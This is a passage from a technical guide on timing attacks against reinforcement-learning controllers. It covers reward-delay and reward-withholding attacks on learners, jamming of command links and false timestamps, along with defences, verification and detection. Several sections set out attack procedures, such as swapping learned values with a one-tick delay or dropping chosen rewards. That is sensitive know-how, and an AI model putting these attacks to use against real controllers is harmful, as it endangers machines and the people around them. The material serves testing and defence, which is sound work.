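Reward delay matters for a controller that trains on the real machine or keeps adapting after deployment, if an attacker can interfere with rewards on their way to the learner. The rewards may cross a network, for example from a camera computer that measures how well a robot keeps to its lane. They may also pass between two programs on one computer, where an attacker who controls when the programs run can delay them. A tester can skip this test for a policy that trained on an isolated machine and no longer changes, because a fixed policy doesn't use rewards and delaying them cannot change what it does.

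A late reward changes the policy itself, so the controller may keep behaving badly long after the attack has ended, whereas a late observation stops doing harm once fresh data arrive and the machine recovers.

### How one tick of delay swaps two actions

Q-learning, the method behind DQN, moves its estimate for an action towards each reward that it credits to that action. Suppose a machine has a single state and two actions. Action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, and ignoring future rewards, the update is

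new Q(a) = Q(a) + 0.5·(r − Q(a)).

The learner alternates between actions A and B, and its estimates for both start at 0. An attacker delays every reward by one tick, and the learner credits whatever arrives to the action it has just taken. On tick 1 no reward has arrived, so the learner counts the reward as 0.

| Tick | Action | Reward earned | Reward received | Q(A) | Q(B) | Q(A) without delay | Q(B) without delay |
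|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |

After six ticks, the learner rates B above A, even though A earns 1 and B earns 0. If it always chooses B from then on, it earns nothing and Q(B) halves on every tick. But Q(B) never falls below Q(A), so the learner doesn't switch. Trying A once doesn't help, because the delay credits A with the 0 from the preceding B and credits the next B with A's 1.

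The swap depends on the learner alternating between its two actions. With a two-tick delay, the learner credits each A with the reward from an earlier A, so it gets the right answer. If it picks actions at random, a one-tick delay makes the reward unrelated to the current action, and both estimates stay near 0.5. A longer delay can do less harm than a shorter one, so a tester should try several.

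### Delayed rewards in two video games

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume synchrony, meaning that the reward received on a tick belongs to that tick's state and action. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this assumption. The attacker has taken over the scheduler, which decides when programs run on the robot's computer, and can therefore change when rewards arrive. The attacker can also read the learner's memory, including its Q-function, but cannot write to it, and so cannot change the rewards' values.

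The attacker keeps a buffer of recent rewards. On each tick it adds the true reward to the buffer, then chooses one stored reward to pass to the learner. It can hold a reward for at most eight ticks before discarding it. The learner therefore records a transition (state, action, reward and next state) in which only the reward is wrong.

Sarkar and colleagues gave the attacker two possible goals. An untargeted attack tries to make the final policy score as low as possible, while a targeted attack tries to make it take a chosen action in chosen states. The attacker is itself a deep Q-network. The outcome of the learner's training comes too late to guide it, so it receives a substitute reward on every tick:

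- For an untargeted attack, the substitute is −Σ π'(a)·Q(a), where Q holds the learner's current estimates and π' its predicted action probabilities after the next update. It is high when the update pushes the learner towards actions that it currently rates as poor.
- For a targeted attack, the substitute is positive if the update brings the learner's action probabilities closer to the target, and negative if it moves them away.

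They also tried a targeted attack that needs no training. The attacker sends the learner the largest reward in the buffer when the learner prefers the target action, and the smallest when it prefers another action. In states the attacker doesn't care about, it picks a reward at random.

The tests used the video games Pong and Breakout, with a variant of DQN as the learner. One simple baseline passed on a random reward from the buffer, and the other delayed every reward by eight ticks. Normal training was highly effective in both games, but the untargeted attack held the learner's score near −21 in Pong, which means losing almost every point, and near zero in Breakout. The trained attacker did no better than the baselines, and raising the delay limit from 8 to 16 ticks made the attack only slightly stronger.

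The attacks also ruined policies that had already learned to play, with scores falling steeply as training continued. Simple baseline attacks did as much damage as the trained attacker. This experiment most closely resembles a deployed controller that keeps adapting. It also shows that an attacker needs far less access than the paper's threat model allows, because delaying every reward by eight ticks doesn't require access to the learner's memory.

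The goal of the targeted attacks was to make the controller choose "do not move" in states where a well-trained policy would have moved. The trained attacker and the simple rule both succeeded much more often than the baselines, whose success rates stayed near chance or fell slightly. Doubling the delay limit made no difference. Sarkar and colleagues give the success rates only in graphs. A later survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports success in 75% of target states, but that figure is not in the text of the original paper, so a tester should not use it as a benchmark.

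### Delays that keep rewards in order

The learner can securely timestamp rewards and reject any older than the last one it accepted. Sarkar and colleagues tested this defence with a second threat model, in which the attacker can delay or drop rewards but cannot reorder them. In their algorithm, the attacker collects up to eight rewards, drops a few of the oldest and releases the rest in order, and the learner matches them to its transitions in that order.

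The two-action example shows why this defence fails. The rewards for A, B, A and B are 1, 0, 1 and 0. If the attacker drops the first, the learner receives 0, 1 and 0, and credits A with 0 and B with 1. The values are swapped again, but the check doesn't detect it because the timestamps still increase. It compares each reward's timestamp with the previous reward's, not with that of the transition that earned it.

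Under this attack, the Pong score was still close to −20, and the Breakout score was far below normal. Dropping rewards at random was also very harmful, but here the trained attacker clearly outperformed that baseline. Its targeted version also succeeded more often than random dropping.

These results are from 2022 and cover two games and one family of learning algorithms. They may overstate the danger for some robots. In Pong, every reward is zero except for a 1 or −1 when someone scores, so a shift of a few ticks attaches the point to the wrong moment. If a robot is rewarded on every tick for staying near its path, its reward from eight ticks ago may be almost the same as its current one. A robot rewarded only for a completed grasp is more like Pong.

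### Learning from a longer window of rewards

A constant delay does not necessarily stop a controller from learning. In *Delay-Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranging-Free Channel Access under Mobility*, Ye, Ye and Fu (2026) studied a simulated underwater vehicle that learns when to send acoustic signals. Its reward depends on an acknowledgement that travels back through the water. If the signal takes D ticks each way, the reward for an action arrives 2D + 1 ticks later, so an update that uses only the next reward credits the wrong action.

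Their remedy is to learn from the rewards over a window of at least 2·D_max + 1 ticks, where D_max is the longest one-way delay. With D_max = 5, the minimum is 11 ticks, and they used 12. The window also contains rewards for earlier actions, but these add the same amount whichever action the learner takes now, so they don't change which action is best.

In the two-action example with one tick of delay, a window of two ticks is enough if the learner picks actions at random. After A, it receives an average of 0.5 from the previous action and then 1 from A, for an average total of 1.5. After B, the average total is 0.5, so the gap between A and B is 1, which is correct. If the learner strictly alternated between the actions, both totals would be 1, so it also has to vary the order in which it tries them.

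An attacker can break the assumption behind this remedy. The attacker described by Sarkar and colleagues sees the learner's action before choosing which reward to pass on, so it can try to fill the window with low rewards after A and high ones after B. A dropped reward never enters the window. A tester should therefore test such a learner with reordered and dropped rewards, even if it copes well with a constant delay.

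### Binding each reward to its transition

A more direct defence is to label every reward with the transition that earned it. The learner gives each transition a unique number, and the program that calculates the reward returns that number with the value. A message authentication code, a cryptographic check that needs a secret key, covers both the number and the value. The learner stores each transition and learns from it only after the matching reward arrives.

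This stops the attacks in the two-action example. A's reward can only update Q(A), no matter when it arrives or what the attacker dropped before it. The learner can also reject a replayed reward, because that transition already has a reward.

The label has to be attached to the sensor data from which the program calculates the reward. Suppose the program reads the newest camera image, and the attacker delays its run for tick 5 by three ticks. The program will then calculate the reward from the scene at tick 8 and label it "tick 5", and this incorrect reward will pass the authentication check.

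Correctly labelled rewards can still arrive late because, as with the attacks on clocks, authentication cannot prevent delay. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* found that an attacker could in theory delay encrypted commands by up to about 48 hours in some configurations. The attacker could not read the messages but could recognise them by their size and timing.

If all the labelled rewards eventually arrive, the delay mainly slows learning. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* for tasks with a finite number of states, and for some larger tasks with a linear structure. In their setting, an adversary chooses the delays in advance, and the losses (negative rewards) from each episode arrive some episodes later. Their bound on the extra loss caused by delay grows with the square root of the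 total delay. If every episode's losses arrive 8 episodes late, the total delay over 10,000 episodes is 80,000. Its square root is 283, or 0.028 per episode, and this falls to 0.0028 per episode over a million episodes. For tasks with a finite number of states, the bound also multiplies this term by the cube of the episode length, which is 8 million for a 200-tick episode, so it can't be used to predict how long a robot would need to learn.

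### Missing and late rewards

An attacker can mislead the learner by choosing which rewards to drop, even if all the rewards are correctly labelled. Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 50%, and the learner tries both equally often. The attacker withholds half of A's successes. Out of 100 trials of A, the learner sees 30 successes and 40 failures, a success rate of 43%, and prefers B. The attacker has withheld only 15% of all rewards and changed none. Encryption makes it harder to pick out the successes, but someone who can watch the robot may be able to tell when it has succeeded.

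Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, for a learner that chooses repeatedly between actions in a single state. If rewards go missing at random and a share p arrives, their bound on the reward lost while learning grows by a factor of about 1/p, which is 1.18 when 15% are missing. If the delay depends on the value of the reward, the average of the rewards that arrive can be biased. Their defence widens the learner's range of possible values for each action. In the example, the 30 missing trials of A could all be failures or all successes, so A's success rate over all its trials must lie between 30% and 60%. B's 50% is inside that range, so the learner does not rule out A.

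Because of this caution, the guarantee depends on how long it takes for a share 1 − Δ/4 of the rewards to arrive, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward between the best action and any other. If the difference is 0.1, that share is 97.5%, so an attacker who permanently withholds 15% of rewards makes the wait infinite and the guarantee uninformative.

If the learner counts a missing reward as zero, an action that always earns 1 but whose reward never arrives looks the same as one that always earns 0, as Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*. The learner should instead mark the reward as missing, and the tester should count missing rewards separately for each action and, where possible, each outcome.

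A reward that arrives after the update raises a similar problem. DQN stores past transitions and can use one with a late reward in a later update. PPO normally discards its data after each round of updates, so a reward that misses the round is effectively lost. Late rewards are also lost if the learner sets a time limit for them, but if it waits indefinitely, an attacker can stall learning by delaying rewards.

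An attacker who cannot drop anything may still influence learning by choosing which transitions are completed first. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, changed only the order of genuine training data for image and language models. The reordering could prevent a model from learning or teach it behaviour the attacker had chosen. They did not test reinforcement learning, and a learner that samples at random from a large store of old transitions may be less exposed.

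### Delayed rewards and falsified rewards

Much of the research on reward attacks concerns false values. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the attacker adds a chosen amount to the true reward. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021), the attacker reverses the reward's sign when the learner reaches a goal. In *When Critics Disagree* (2026), the attacker subtracts a small amount from the reward at sensitive moments in the training of a wireless control system.

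Defences against false values may not help against delay. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) protects a learner by filtering out corrupted rewards. In the two-action example, a filter for unusual values would find nothing, because the learner receives the same mixture of zeros and ones as it would without an attack. The table compares the two defences against delay, assuming that the attacker does not have the secret key and that the timestamps are authenticated too.

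| Attack on the reward | Order check | Authenticated label |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two rewards | Stops it | Stops it |
| Drop one so that later rewards shift to the wrong actions | Does not stop it | Stops the shift, but the dropped reward is lost |
| Withhold rewards for chosen outcomes | Does not stop it | Does not stop it, but shows which are missing |
| Deliver a reward after the update | Does not stop it | Does not stop it, but shows which transition it belongs to |
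| Change the value on the way | Stops it only if the check covers the value | Stops it |

### Training runs for the test

The tester can start with fixed delays of one, two, four and eight ticks, which take no effort to design. In the untargeted experiments, a fixed delay of eight ticks was as harmful as the trained attacker. The tester can then try drawing rewards at random from a buffer, dropping some rewards while keeping the rest in order, and withholding rewards only when one chosen action succeeds. Each condition needs several training runs with different random seeds, because reinforcement learning results vary even without an attack. For a controller that adapts after deployment, the tester should start the runs from its trained policy and record how many updates it takes for performance to fall below an acceptable level.

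After each run, the tester should freeze the policy and measure it with normal timing, so that the score reflects only what the controller has learned. Repeating the runs with authenticated labels shows how much of the damage came from rewards credited to the wrong transitions. Any remaining damage comes from missing or late rewards. A learner that stops updating when too many rewards are missing can at least keep its last good policy.

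## Building a controller that tolerates delay and loss

The right design depends on what the designer knows about the delay. If the delay is constant and known, the controller only needs to store its recent commands. If it varies at random, the controller also has to estimate how old each measurement is. If an attacker chooses the delay, the controller must perform well in the worst case the attack budget allows, not just on average, because the attacker will look for that case.

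### A known, constant delay

Suppose each command takes d ticks to reach the actuator. The next state then depends on the current state s(k) and on a(k−d), the command from d ticks ago. State augmentation adds the last d commands to the policy's input:

z(k) = [ s(k), a(k−1), a(k−2), …, a(k−d) ].

At the next tick, the machine applies a(k−d), which is in the list. The controller then removes that command from the list and adds a(k). The probabilities of z(k+1) therefore depend only on z(k) and the new command, so the Markov assumption holds again. The same argument works for late measurements, except that the list contains s(k−d) and the d commands that have acted on the machine since that measurement.

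If each command has four values and the delay is five ticks, the policy gets 5 × 4 = 20 extra inputs, which a neural network can handle easily. Remembering past commands was a serious obstacle for methods that stored a value for every combination in a table, because even with only four possible actions, remembering five commands makes the table 4⁵ = 1,024 times larger.

A policy can fail to learn without the command list. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, used SAC to train policies on a simple simulated robot task with a one-tick delay. The policy learned the task when it had the list, but the results were close to random when it didn't.

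Alves Neto warns that longer lists slow down learning. His formula for late measurements also includes the current state s(k), which the policy has not yet received. A programmer who copied this formula into a simulator could accidentally give the policy data it would not have on the real machine.

The water-level loop with a gain of 0.8 and measurements two ticks late shows what the list can do. The controller adds its last two commands to the old measurement:

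u(k) = −0.8·[ x(k−2) + u(k−2) + u(k−1) ].

The expression in brackets equals the current level x(k), so the level falls from 1 to 0.2 to 0.04 cm, as it would without delay, instead of swinging more and more widely. The controller still cannot react to a new disturbance for two ticks, because the measurements it has do not yet reflect the disturbance.

This solution works only while the delay stays at two ticks. If an attacker adds a third tick of delay, the bracket leaves out one command. The level falls to 0.01 cm by tick 3 and then drops to −0.64 cm, because the controller corrects the original error a second time. Later swings grow by about 7% per tick.

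### Random delays

If the delay varies but has a known maximum, the controller can store enough past commands to cover the worst case. Ikemoto and Ushio did this for a simulated Chua circuit, an electronic circuit that can behave chaotically. Delays ranged from one to three ticks in each direction, and they assumed a maximum of four. The sensor measured only two of the circuit's three variables, so the policy also received earlier measurements, for a total of 22 inputs. It learned to stabilise the circuit, but they did not compare it with a policy that lacked the command history. The method assumes that packets are never lost or reordered, but an attacker can cause either.

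Timestamps let the controller measure the delay instead of assuming the worst case. In Ramstedt and colleagues' scheme, the machine labels each measurement with the last command it had applied. Suppose a measurement labelled 40 arrives as the controller is about to compute command 46. The measurement does not yet reflect commands 41 to 45, so the total delay is five ticks. The water-level controller could use such a label to add three past commands when the delay rises to three ticks.

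The label refers to the controller's own list of commands, so a wrong clock on the machine does not affect the total delay. The two computers need synchronised clocks to divide that total into measurement delay and command delay. Authentication does not stop a compromised sensor computer from sending a false label, just as it does not stop one from sending a false timestamp.

Ramstedt and colleagues recorded Wi-Fi delays between a computer and a flying robot and used them in simulation with 20 ms ticks. Some delays reached 1 s, but a newer message almost always overtook one that was more than 80 ms late, so the researchers could limit the length of the command list. This reasoning fails if an attacker blocks every message, because no newer one arrives. A controller therefore needs a specific rule for long runs of ticks when all its data are too old.

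#### Resampling old experience

Delay also makes it harder to learn which command led to which reward. Summing several consecutive rewards would help, but SAC learns from stored experience, much of which comes from earlier versions of the policy. Rewards from that experience normally reflect what an older policy did, so their sum can be a wrong estimate for the new one.

Ramstedt and colleagues noticed that delay makes part of this old experience reusable. If the total delay is five ticks, commands chosen from now on cannot affect the next five observations to arrive. The learner can therefore take a stored five-tick fragment and replace the commands the old policy chose during it with those the current policy would choose, while keeping the recorded observations and rewards. The fragment is then a valid sample of the current policy's behaviour, and the learner can use all five rewards. With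 random delays, the fragment must end before the first observation that a replaced command could have influenced.

Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC) learned much better than SAC on simulated robots with a constant delay of five ticks, although SAC had the same command list. DCAC also did better with the recorded Wi-Fi delays, but none of the methods learned to control Ant, a four-legged robot, under those delays. According to the theory, the resampled fragments are correct only if the learner knows the delays, so a false label could corrupt training as well as control.

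#### Memory and prediction

A recurrent policy does not need a list of fixed length. It carries a set of numbers h from one tick to the next:

h(k) = f( h(k−1), o(k), a(k−1) ),

where o(k) is the latest observation and f is part of the neural network. Training has to discover which past events are worth keeping in h. According to Alves Neto, this takes more memory and computation than training an ordinary network, and long delays make it difficult for the learner to connect a reward to the event that caused it.

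A predictive model uses the latest measurement to calculate what the pending commands will do to the machine. For the water level, the model is a simple sum. For a robot, another neural network usually has to learn it. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) represents the machine as connected nodes and learns how an action's effect spreads between them. The paper reports better results than baseline methods on simulated control tasks with random delays.

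Another option, used in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent*, is to hold every measurement until it reaches the maximum age, which turns a random delay into a constant one. However, the controller then always has to work with the longest delay. If delays average 30 ms and can reach 100 ms, it acts on data that is 100 ms old even when the network is fast.

The recent methods are hard to rank. Alves Neto lists standard benchmarks as an open problem, and a method that beats one set of baselines may not do so on another machine or under another pattern of delays. A designer can compare a few methods on delays recorded from the real network, starting with a plain command list and timestamps.

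### Why random delays do not cover chosen ones

The drone in the earlier threat model faces an attacker who can block 10 ticks in any 100, including ten in a row. If a designer trains the drone's policy with each command independently having a 10% chance of being lost, the loss rate matches the attacker's average, but training will almost certainly never include a ten-tick burst. The chance that ten given commands in a row are all lost is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so the expected number of such bursts in 10 million ticks of training is about 0.001.

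The designer can add bursts to the training, but if they start at random times, the controller can remain vulnerable to rare, badly timed ones. Suppose one burst in 1,000 starts at a moment when it causes a crash, and a crash reduces the reward by 500 points. These crashes lower the average reward by only 0.5 points per burst, which is easy to miss among the ordinary variations in training. An attacker who can recognise such moments will start every burst at one of them.

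In Xiong and Chang's driving experiments, testing the PPO policy with random delays to one sensor did not show how badly it would do under delays with learned timing. But the policy had not been trained on any delays, so the result does not measure how much training on delays would help.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training includes the attacker in the training process. For timed delay or loss, it could alternate as follows:

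1. Train the policy under normal delays.
2. Freeze the policy and train an attacker to choose which ticks to delay or block, within the attack budget.
3. Freeze the attacker and continue training the policy, with some episodes under attack and others under normal conditions.
4. Train a new attacker against the improved policy and add it to a pool with the old ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, drawing attackers from the whole pool, until new attackers no longer find more damaging attacks.

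The pool of attackers keeps the policy from repeatedly learning and forgetting the same defences. If the first attacker strikes at sharp corners, the policy may learn to slow down there. If the second strikes at junctions, the policy can forget to slow down at corners as it adapts, unless it continues to train against the first attacker.

A weak attacker makes this procedure look successful too early. The final test therefore needs attackers that were not used in training. After each round, the designer should also check performance without an attack, because a robot can avoid many crashes by hardly moving.

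Published experiments that complete this cycle for timed delay or loss are hard to find. Xiong and Chang stop at step 2, training the attacker while keeping the driving policy fixed. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* does the same with its controllers. Kos and Song's retraining in Pong gave encouraging results, but their attacker changed the values in the image rather than their timing. Alves Neto points out that most robust reinforcement learning methods were not designed for delays. Adversarial training against timing attacks is reasonable to try, but there is little direct evidence yet of how well it works.

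Memory may be especially useful in this training. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) considers an attacker who chooses what the policy observes at every tick. It argues that a policy with access to past observations can do better than any policy that sees only the latest one, because it can detect and exploit patterns in the attack. For example, a frozen camera image looks like an ordinary picture of a road on its own, but a policy with memory could learn to rely less on the camera when earlier images and commands imply that the car is moving.

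### Sending several commands at once

To protect against lost commands, the controller can send the current command and a sequence of future ones in each packet. The actuator stores the sequence and applies the commands in order until a newer packet arrives. If the drone's longest burst of lost packets lasts ten ticks, each packet needs the current command and at least ten more.

In the water-level loop without delay, the controller can predict that its commands will be −0.8, −0.16 and −0.032. Suppose the first packet arrives and the next two are lost. The table compares this sequence with hold-last, first without a disturbance and then with 1 cm of water unexpectedly added at tick 1.

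| Fallback and event | Level at tick 1 (cm) | Tick 2 | Tick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored sequence, nothing unexpected | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Hold-last, nothing unexpected | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.40 |
| Stored sequence, 1 cm added | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Hold-last, 1 cm added | 1.20 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The stored sequence works very well as long as the prediction is right. When someone adds water, the stored sequence corrects almost none of the new error. Hold-last happens to do better in that case because its oversized correction removes some of the extra water.

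Relying on a stored sequence is riskier for a machine that falls over without control. In the earlier system dx/dt = x + u, an unforeseen error grows by a factor of e every second, and the sequence cannot respond to it. A push of 0.05 becomes 0.14 after one second and 0.37 after two. A longer sequence covers longer bursts, but its last commands rely on the oldest predictions.

When delay is random, the right command sequence depends on when the packet arrives. Wikman and colleagues therefore send a matrix of commands, in which each row is a sequence for a different arrival time. A learned model predicts the state from which each sequence would start. With five possible arrival times, ten commands per row and four values per command, the packet contains 200 numbers instead of the four needed for a single command.

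The controller also has to evaluate its policy 50 times per tick to fill this matrix. If each evaluation takes 0.2 ms, they take 10 ms of a 20 ms tick, not counting the time to run the predictive model. The designer should check that the remaining time is enough to tolerate an attack on computation.

The actuator should accept a new sequence only if it is authentic and newer than the stored one. Otherwise, an attacker could replay one old packet and control the machine's movement for many ticks. The actuator also needs a rule for when the sequence runs out, such as switching to a backup controller on the machine.

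### Run-time assurance, step by step

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, developed the self-triggered controller with run-time assurance that the jamming experiments later attacked. At each update it goes through these steps:

1. The policy observes the state and proposes a command and a waiting time τ of one to eight ticks.
2. The monitor predicts a safety-critical quantity q, such as the tilt of a pole, at the end of the wait.
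3. If the prediction is outside the safe limits, the monitor replaces the command with one from a backup controller and shortens the wait to one tick.
4. The actuator holds the chosen command until the next update.

The prediction uses the current value of q, its rate of change q̇ and the acceleration q̈ that the proposed command would cause:

predicted q = q + τ·q̇ + ½·τ²·q̈.

Suppose a pole leans by 2° and moves outwards at 10° per second, with a predicted acceleration of 40° per second squared. The predicted tilt is 4.1° after a wait of 0.16 s and 7.2° after 0.32 s. If the limit is 6°, the monitor accepts the command with the shorter wait and rejects it with the longer one.

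The backup is an LQR, the classical feedback law from the jamming experiments. It has to work even if the actuator holds each command for a whole tick. In the earlier example, dx/dt = x + u with u = −2x, holding a command for τ seconds multiplies x by 2 − e^τ. The Lyapunov function V = x² falls if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires τ < 1.10 s. For machines with several state variables, Haroon and colleagues check the equivalent condition with matrices.

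#### What the proof assumes

The proof covers a linear approximation of the machine near a known set point. It also assumes that the state measurement is correct, that the command reaches the actuator, and that the backup's commanded force does not exceed what the actuator can supply. The monitor's limit ensures only that the tilt alone does not require too much force, but a high speed still could.

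As Haroon and colleagues acknowledge, a fall in V does not guarantee that every part of the state stays within its limit. A pole's speed can fall enough to lower V while its angle still increases for a moment.

The proof does not apply to a simulated quadrotor in three dimensions. The chosen tick of 0.04 s is slightly too long for the backup, and in the linear model the error can grow by 19% per update, making it almost six times as large after ten updates. In the tests, the learned policy never triggered the backup, even when the quadrotor's mass was 30% higher or lower than expected. That is good evidence about the policy in those conditions, but the quadrotor did not have a reliable backup.

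#### Fewer messages, larger errors

Haroon and colleagues compared the learned controller with a classical self-triggered controller, which waits as long as its Lyapunov condition allows. The last column compares the overall size of the deviation in tilt for the pendulum and in sideways position for the other two machines.

| Machine | Mean wait, learned (s) | Mean wait, classical (s) | Deviation, learned relative to classical |
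|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.397 | 0.202 | 23 times |
| CartPole | 0.317 | 0.212 | 25 times |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.290 | 0.080 | 17 times |

The learned controllers sent far fewer commands and kept the machines upright in these tests, but they let them stray much further from their set points. A machine that is already far from its set point is less able to survive a burst of lost commands.

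An LQR that used the learned controller's mean wait as a fixed interval lost control of all three machines after an average of 1.1 to 2.4 s. The learned policy avoids this by sending commands often when the machine is moving away from its set point and waiting longer when it is close. An attacker can remove this advantage by blocking the commands sent while the machine is moving away.

The monitor was more effective than penalising unsafe predictions in training. With only the penalty, even the best version of the planar quadrotor's policy violated the limit on up to 35% of steps. But the monitor doesn't give complete protection. In the jamming experiments, one of the CartPole controllers had the same kind of monitor and still often fell over without an attack.

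To allow for jamming, the designer can add the length of the longest burst to the wait used in the prediction. In the pole example, a wait of 0.16 s followed by a burst of 0.2 s gives a predicted tilt of 8.2°, so the monitor would now reject the command. The backup needs the same check. In the one-variable example, the backup's own wait plus the burst must be less than 1.10 s.

### Where to put the backup

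A backup on the ground computer cannot help during a burst, because its commands cross the same blocked link. The backup therefore has to run on the machine, with a direct connection to the actuator and a sensor whose data do not cross that link. On the drone, it could level the aircraft using the onboard tilt sensor and then descend slowly.

The onboard backup also needs a rule for when to take over. If a controller sends a command on every tick, the machine can start the backup after a set number of missing commands. This is harder with a self-triggered controller, which may send nothing for eight ticks when everything is fine. The controller can solve this by including its waiting time in each message. If a message gives a wait of three ticks and nothing arrives by the fourth, the machine can detect the problem.

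Other programs on the machine and delayed sensor readings can still disrupt an onboard backup controller, so it needs reserved processor time and its own tests with delayed readings.

The backup can itself be a learned policy. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, searched for small changes to the state that led to failures in simulation. They used the results to train a detector for dangerous states and an auxiliary policy that takes over when the detector flags one. They reported success rates for the defence between 82.6% and 100% across 20 combinations of machine and policy.

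This approach doesn't need a mathematical model of the machine, but it offers no proof. The attacks changed the machine's state but didn't delay the data. A stale observation from a safe moment could lead the detector to treat a dangerous state as safe, so the designer would have to include stale observations in both the search and the training.

### Designing for false timestamps

Niu and colleagues design a controller for tasks with deadlines in which the attacker can change both timestamps and commands. They treat the problem as a game. The controller commits to a policy, the attacker sees it and chooses the most harmful response, and the designer looks for the policy that does best against that response:

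max over control policies of [ min over attacks of P(the task is completed on time) ].

The calculation has four main stages:

1. Divide the machine's possible states into a finite number of cells, and use simulations to estimate how likely each move between cells is and how long it takes.
2. Combine this model with a second one that tracks the task and its deadlines.
3. Give the controller a small memory in which each setting represents a possible difference between the estimated time and the reported time.
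4. Repeatedly update the probability of success from each state, assuming the most harmful attack, until the best control policy emerges.

In the earlier traffic example, the label is three ticks behind the true time. A controller whose memory is set to a difference of three adds three to the label and plans for the two ticks that actually remain. Niu and colleagues report that their controller had a much higher probability of success in a simulated traffic network than two baseline methods.

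The guarantee covers controllers with a memory of a chosen size. If the memory represents differences from zero to three ticks, the controller has no setting for a difference of five. The guarantee also assumes that the state measurement is correct even when its timestamp is false, and that both sides know the probabilities in the model. The probabilities are estimated from simulations, so they contain errors. If 1,000 runs give an estimate of 5% for the chance of some move, its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points.

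The method is also limited to fairly small problems. Dividing each of six state variables into ten intervals already gives a million cells, before the calculation adds deadlines and memory. It is therefore better suited to a supervisor that chooses the next task than to a neural network that moves a robot's joints based on camera images. It produces a new controller and does not verify an existing one.

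### Proving that a neural controller tolerates missed deadlines

To verify a neural controller, the designer has to bound the commands the network can give and then show that the machine stays safe for every timing pattern within a stated limit. The water-level example is simple enough to verify by hand. Suppose the network chooses the command from the measured error, and the designer has proved that the command always removes between 30% and 50% of that error. Suppose also that the actuator uses hold-last and that the controller never misses two deadlines in a row.

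On a tick with a fresh command, the new level is x(k+1) = (1 − g)·x(k), where g is between 0.3 and 0.5. Its size is at most 70% of the previous level. After a missed deadline, the actuator repeats a command based on the previous measurement:

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−1).

The previous level can be written as x(k−1) = x(k) + g′·x(j), where g′ is the fraction removed on the tick before and x(j) is the measurement used then, which is from tick k−1 or k−2. Substituting this gives

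x(k+1) = (1 − g)·x(k) − g·g′·x(j).

If M is the largest size of the last three levels, the size of the new level is at most (1 − g + g·g′)·M. With g and g′ both between 0.3 and 0.5, this is at most 0.85·M. M therefore shrinks by at least 15% every three ticks, whatever pattern of single misses the attacker chooses. The same bound holds for jitter that delays a command by no more than one tick, provided that the actuator changes its command only at the start of a tick.

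If the controller can miss two deadlines in a row, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.00·M, which no longer proves that the level settles. The loop may still be stable. With a constant delay of two ticks, for example, even the largest gain of 0.5 is below the exact limit of 0.618. The designer would need a more precise proof or a search for a harmful pattern.

The bound on the neural network has to hold for every error the machine can reach. A designer can check this by dividing the range of errors into small intervals and calculating the lowest and highest possible output for each. The network may give a small command even when the error is zero, and the proof can then show only that the level stays within a narrow band. The check is much harder for a policy that reads camera images, because the designer would first have to specify which images the camera can produce.

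The limit on missed deadlines needs its own justification. For computation on the machine, reserved processor time and measured worst-case response times may support it. If commands travel by radio, an attacker who can jam the channel for two ticks can cause more misses than the limit allows, and the proof no longer applies.

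## Detecting a timing attack in time to respond

An alarm is useful only if it comes while the machine can still recover. In the jamming experiments in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, the learned attacker needed on average between 8 and 31 blocked ticks (0.32 to 1.24 s) to crash the simulated machines. These numbers are only a rough guide, because no detector ran in those experiments and the 8-tick figure comes from a controller that often falls over without being attacked. Even so, detection, decision and response may have to fit into about a second.

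The time available to respond is shorter than the time to a crash. If the actuator in the earlier system, dx/dt = x + u, is limited to |u| ≤ 1, no command can bring x back once it exceeds 1. If x starts at 0.2 and a blocked channel leaves u at zero, x reaches 1 after 1.6 s and a failure limit of 3 after 2.7 s. An alarm at 2 s comes before the failure but too late to prevent it.

A detector can look for an attack in four kinds of data:

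| Data | Sign of an attack | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival intervals and timestamps | Messages arrive late or not at all | A delay that grows very slowly; false timestamps |
| Agreement between sensors | Sensors report the same movement at different times | An equal delay on every sensor; any delay while the machine is still |
| Predicted and observed motion | The machine does not move as its latest commands imply | A delay near the set point; false data that fit the model |
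| The learner's value estimates | Rewards and next states differ from what the learner expects | Short or rare attacks |

### A cumulative-sum test on arrival intervals

Suppose a drone receives a command every 20 ms on average, and the intervals vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 ms. An attacker holds each message 2 ms longer than the one before, so the average interval rises to 22 ms. No single interval looks unusual, because 22 ms is only one standard deviation above the original average. But after ten messages, the commands arrive 20 ms late, a delay equal to the original average interval.

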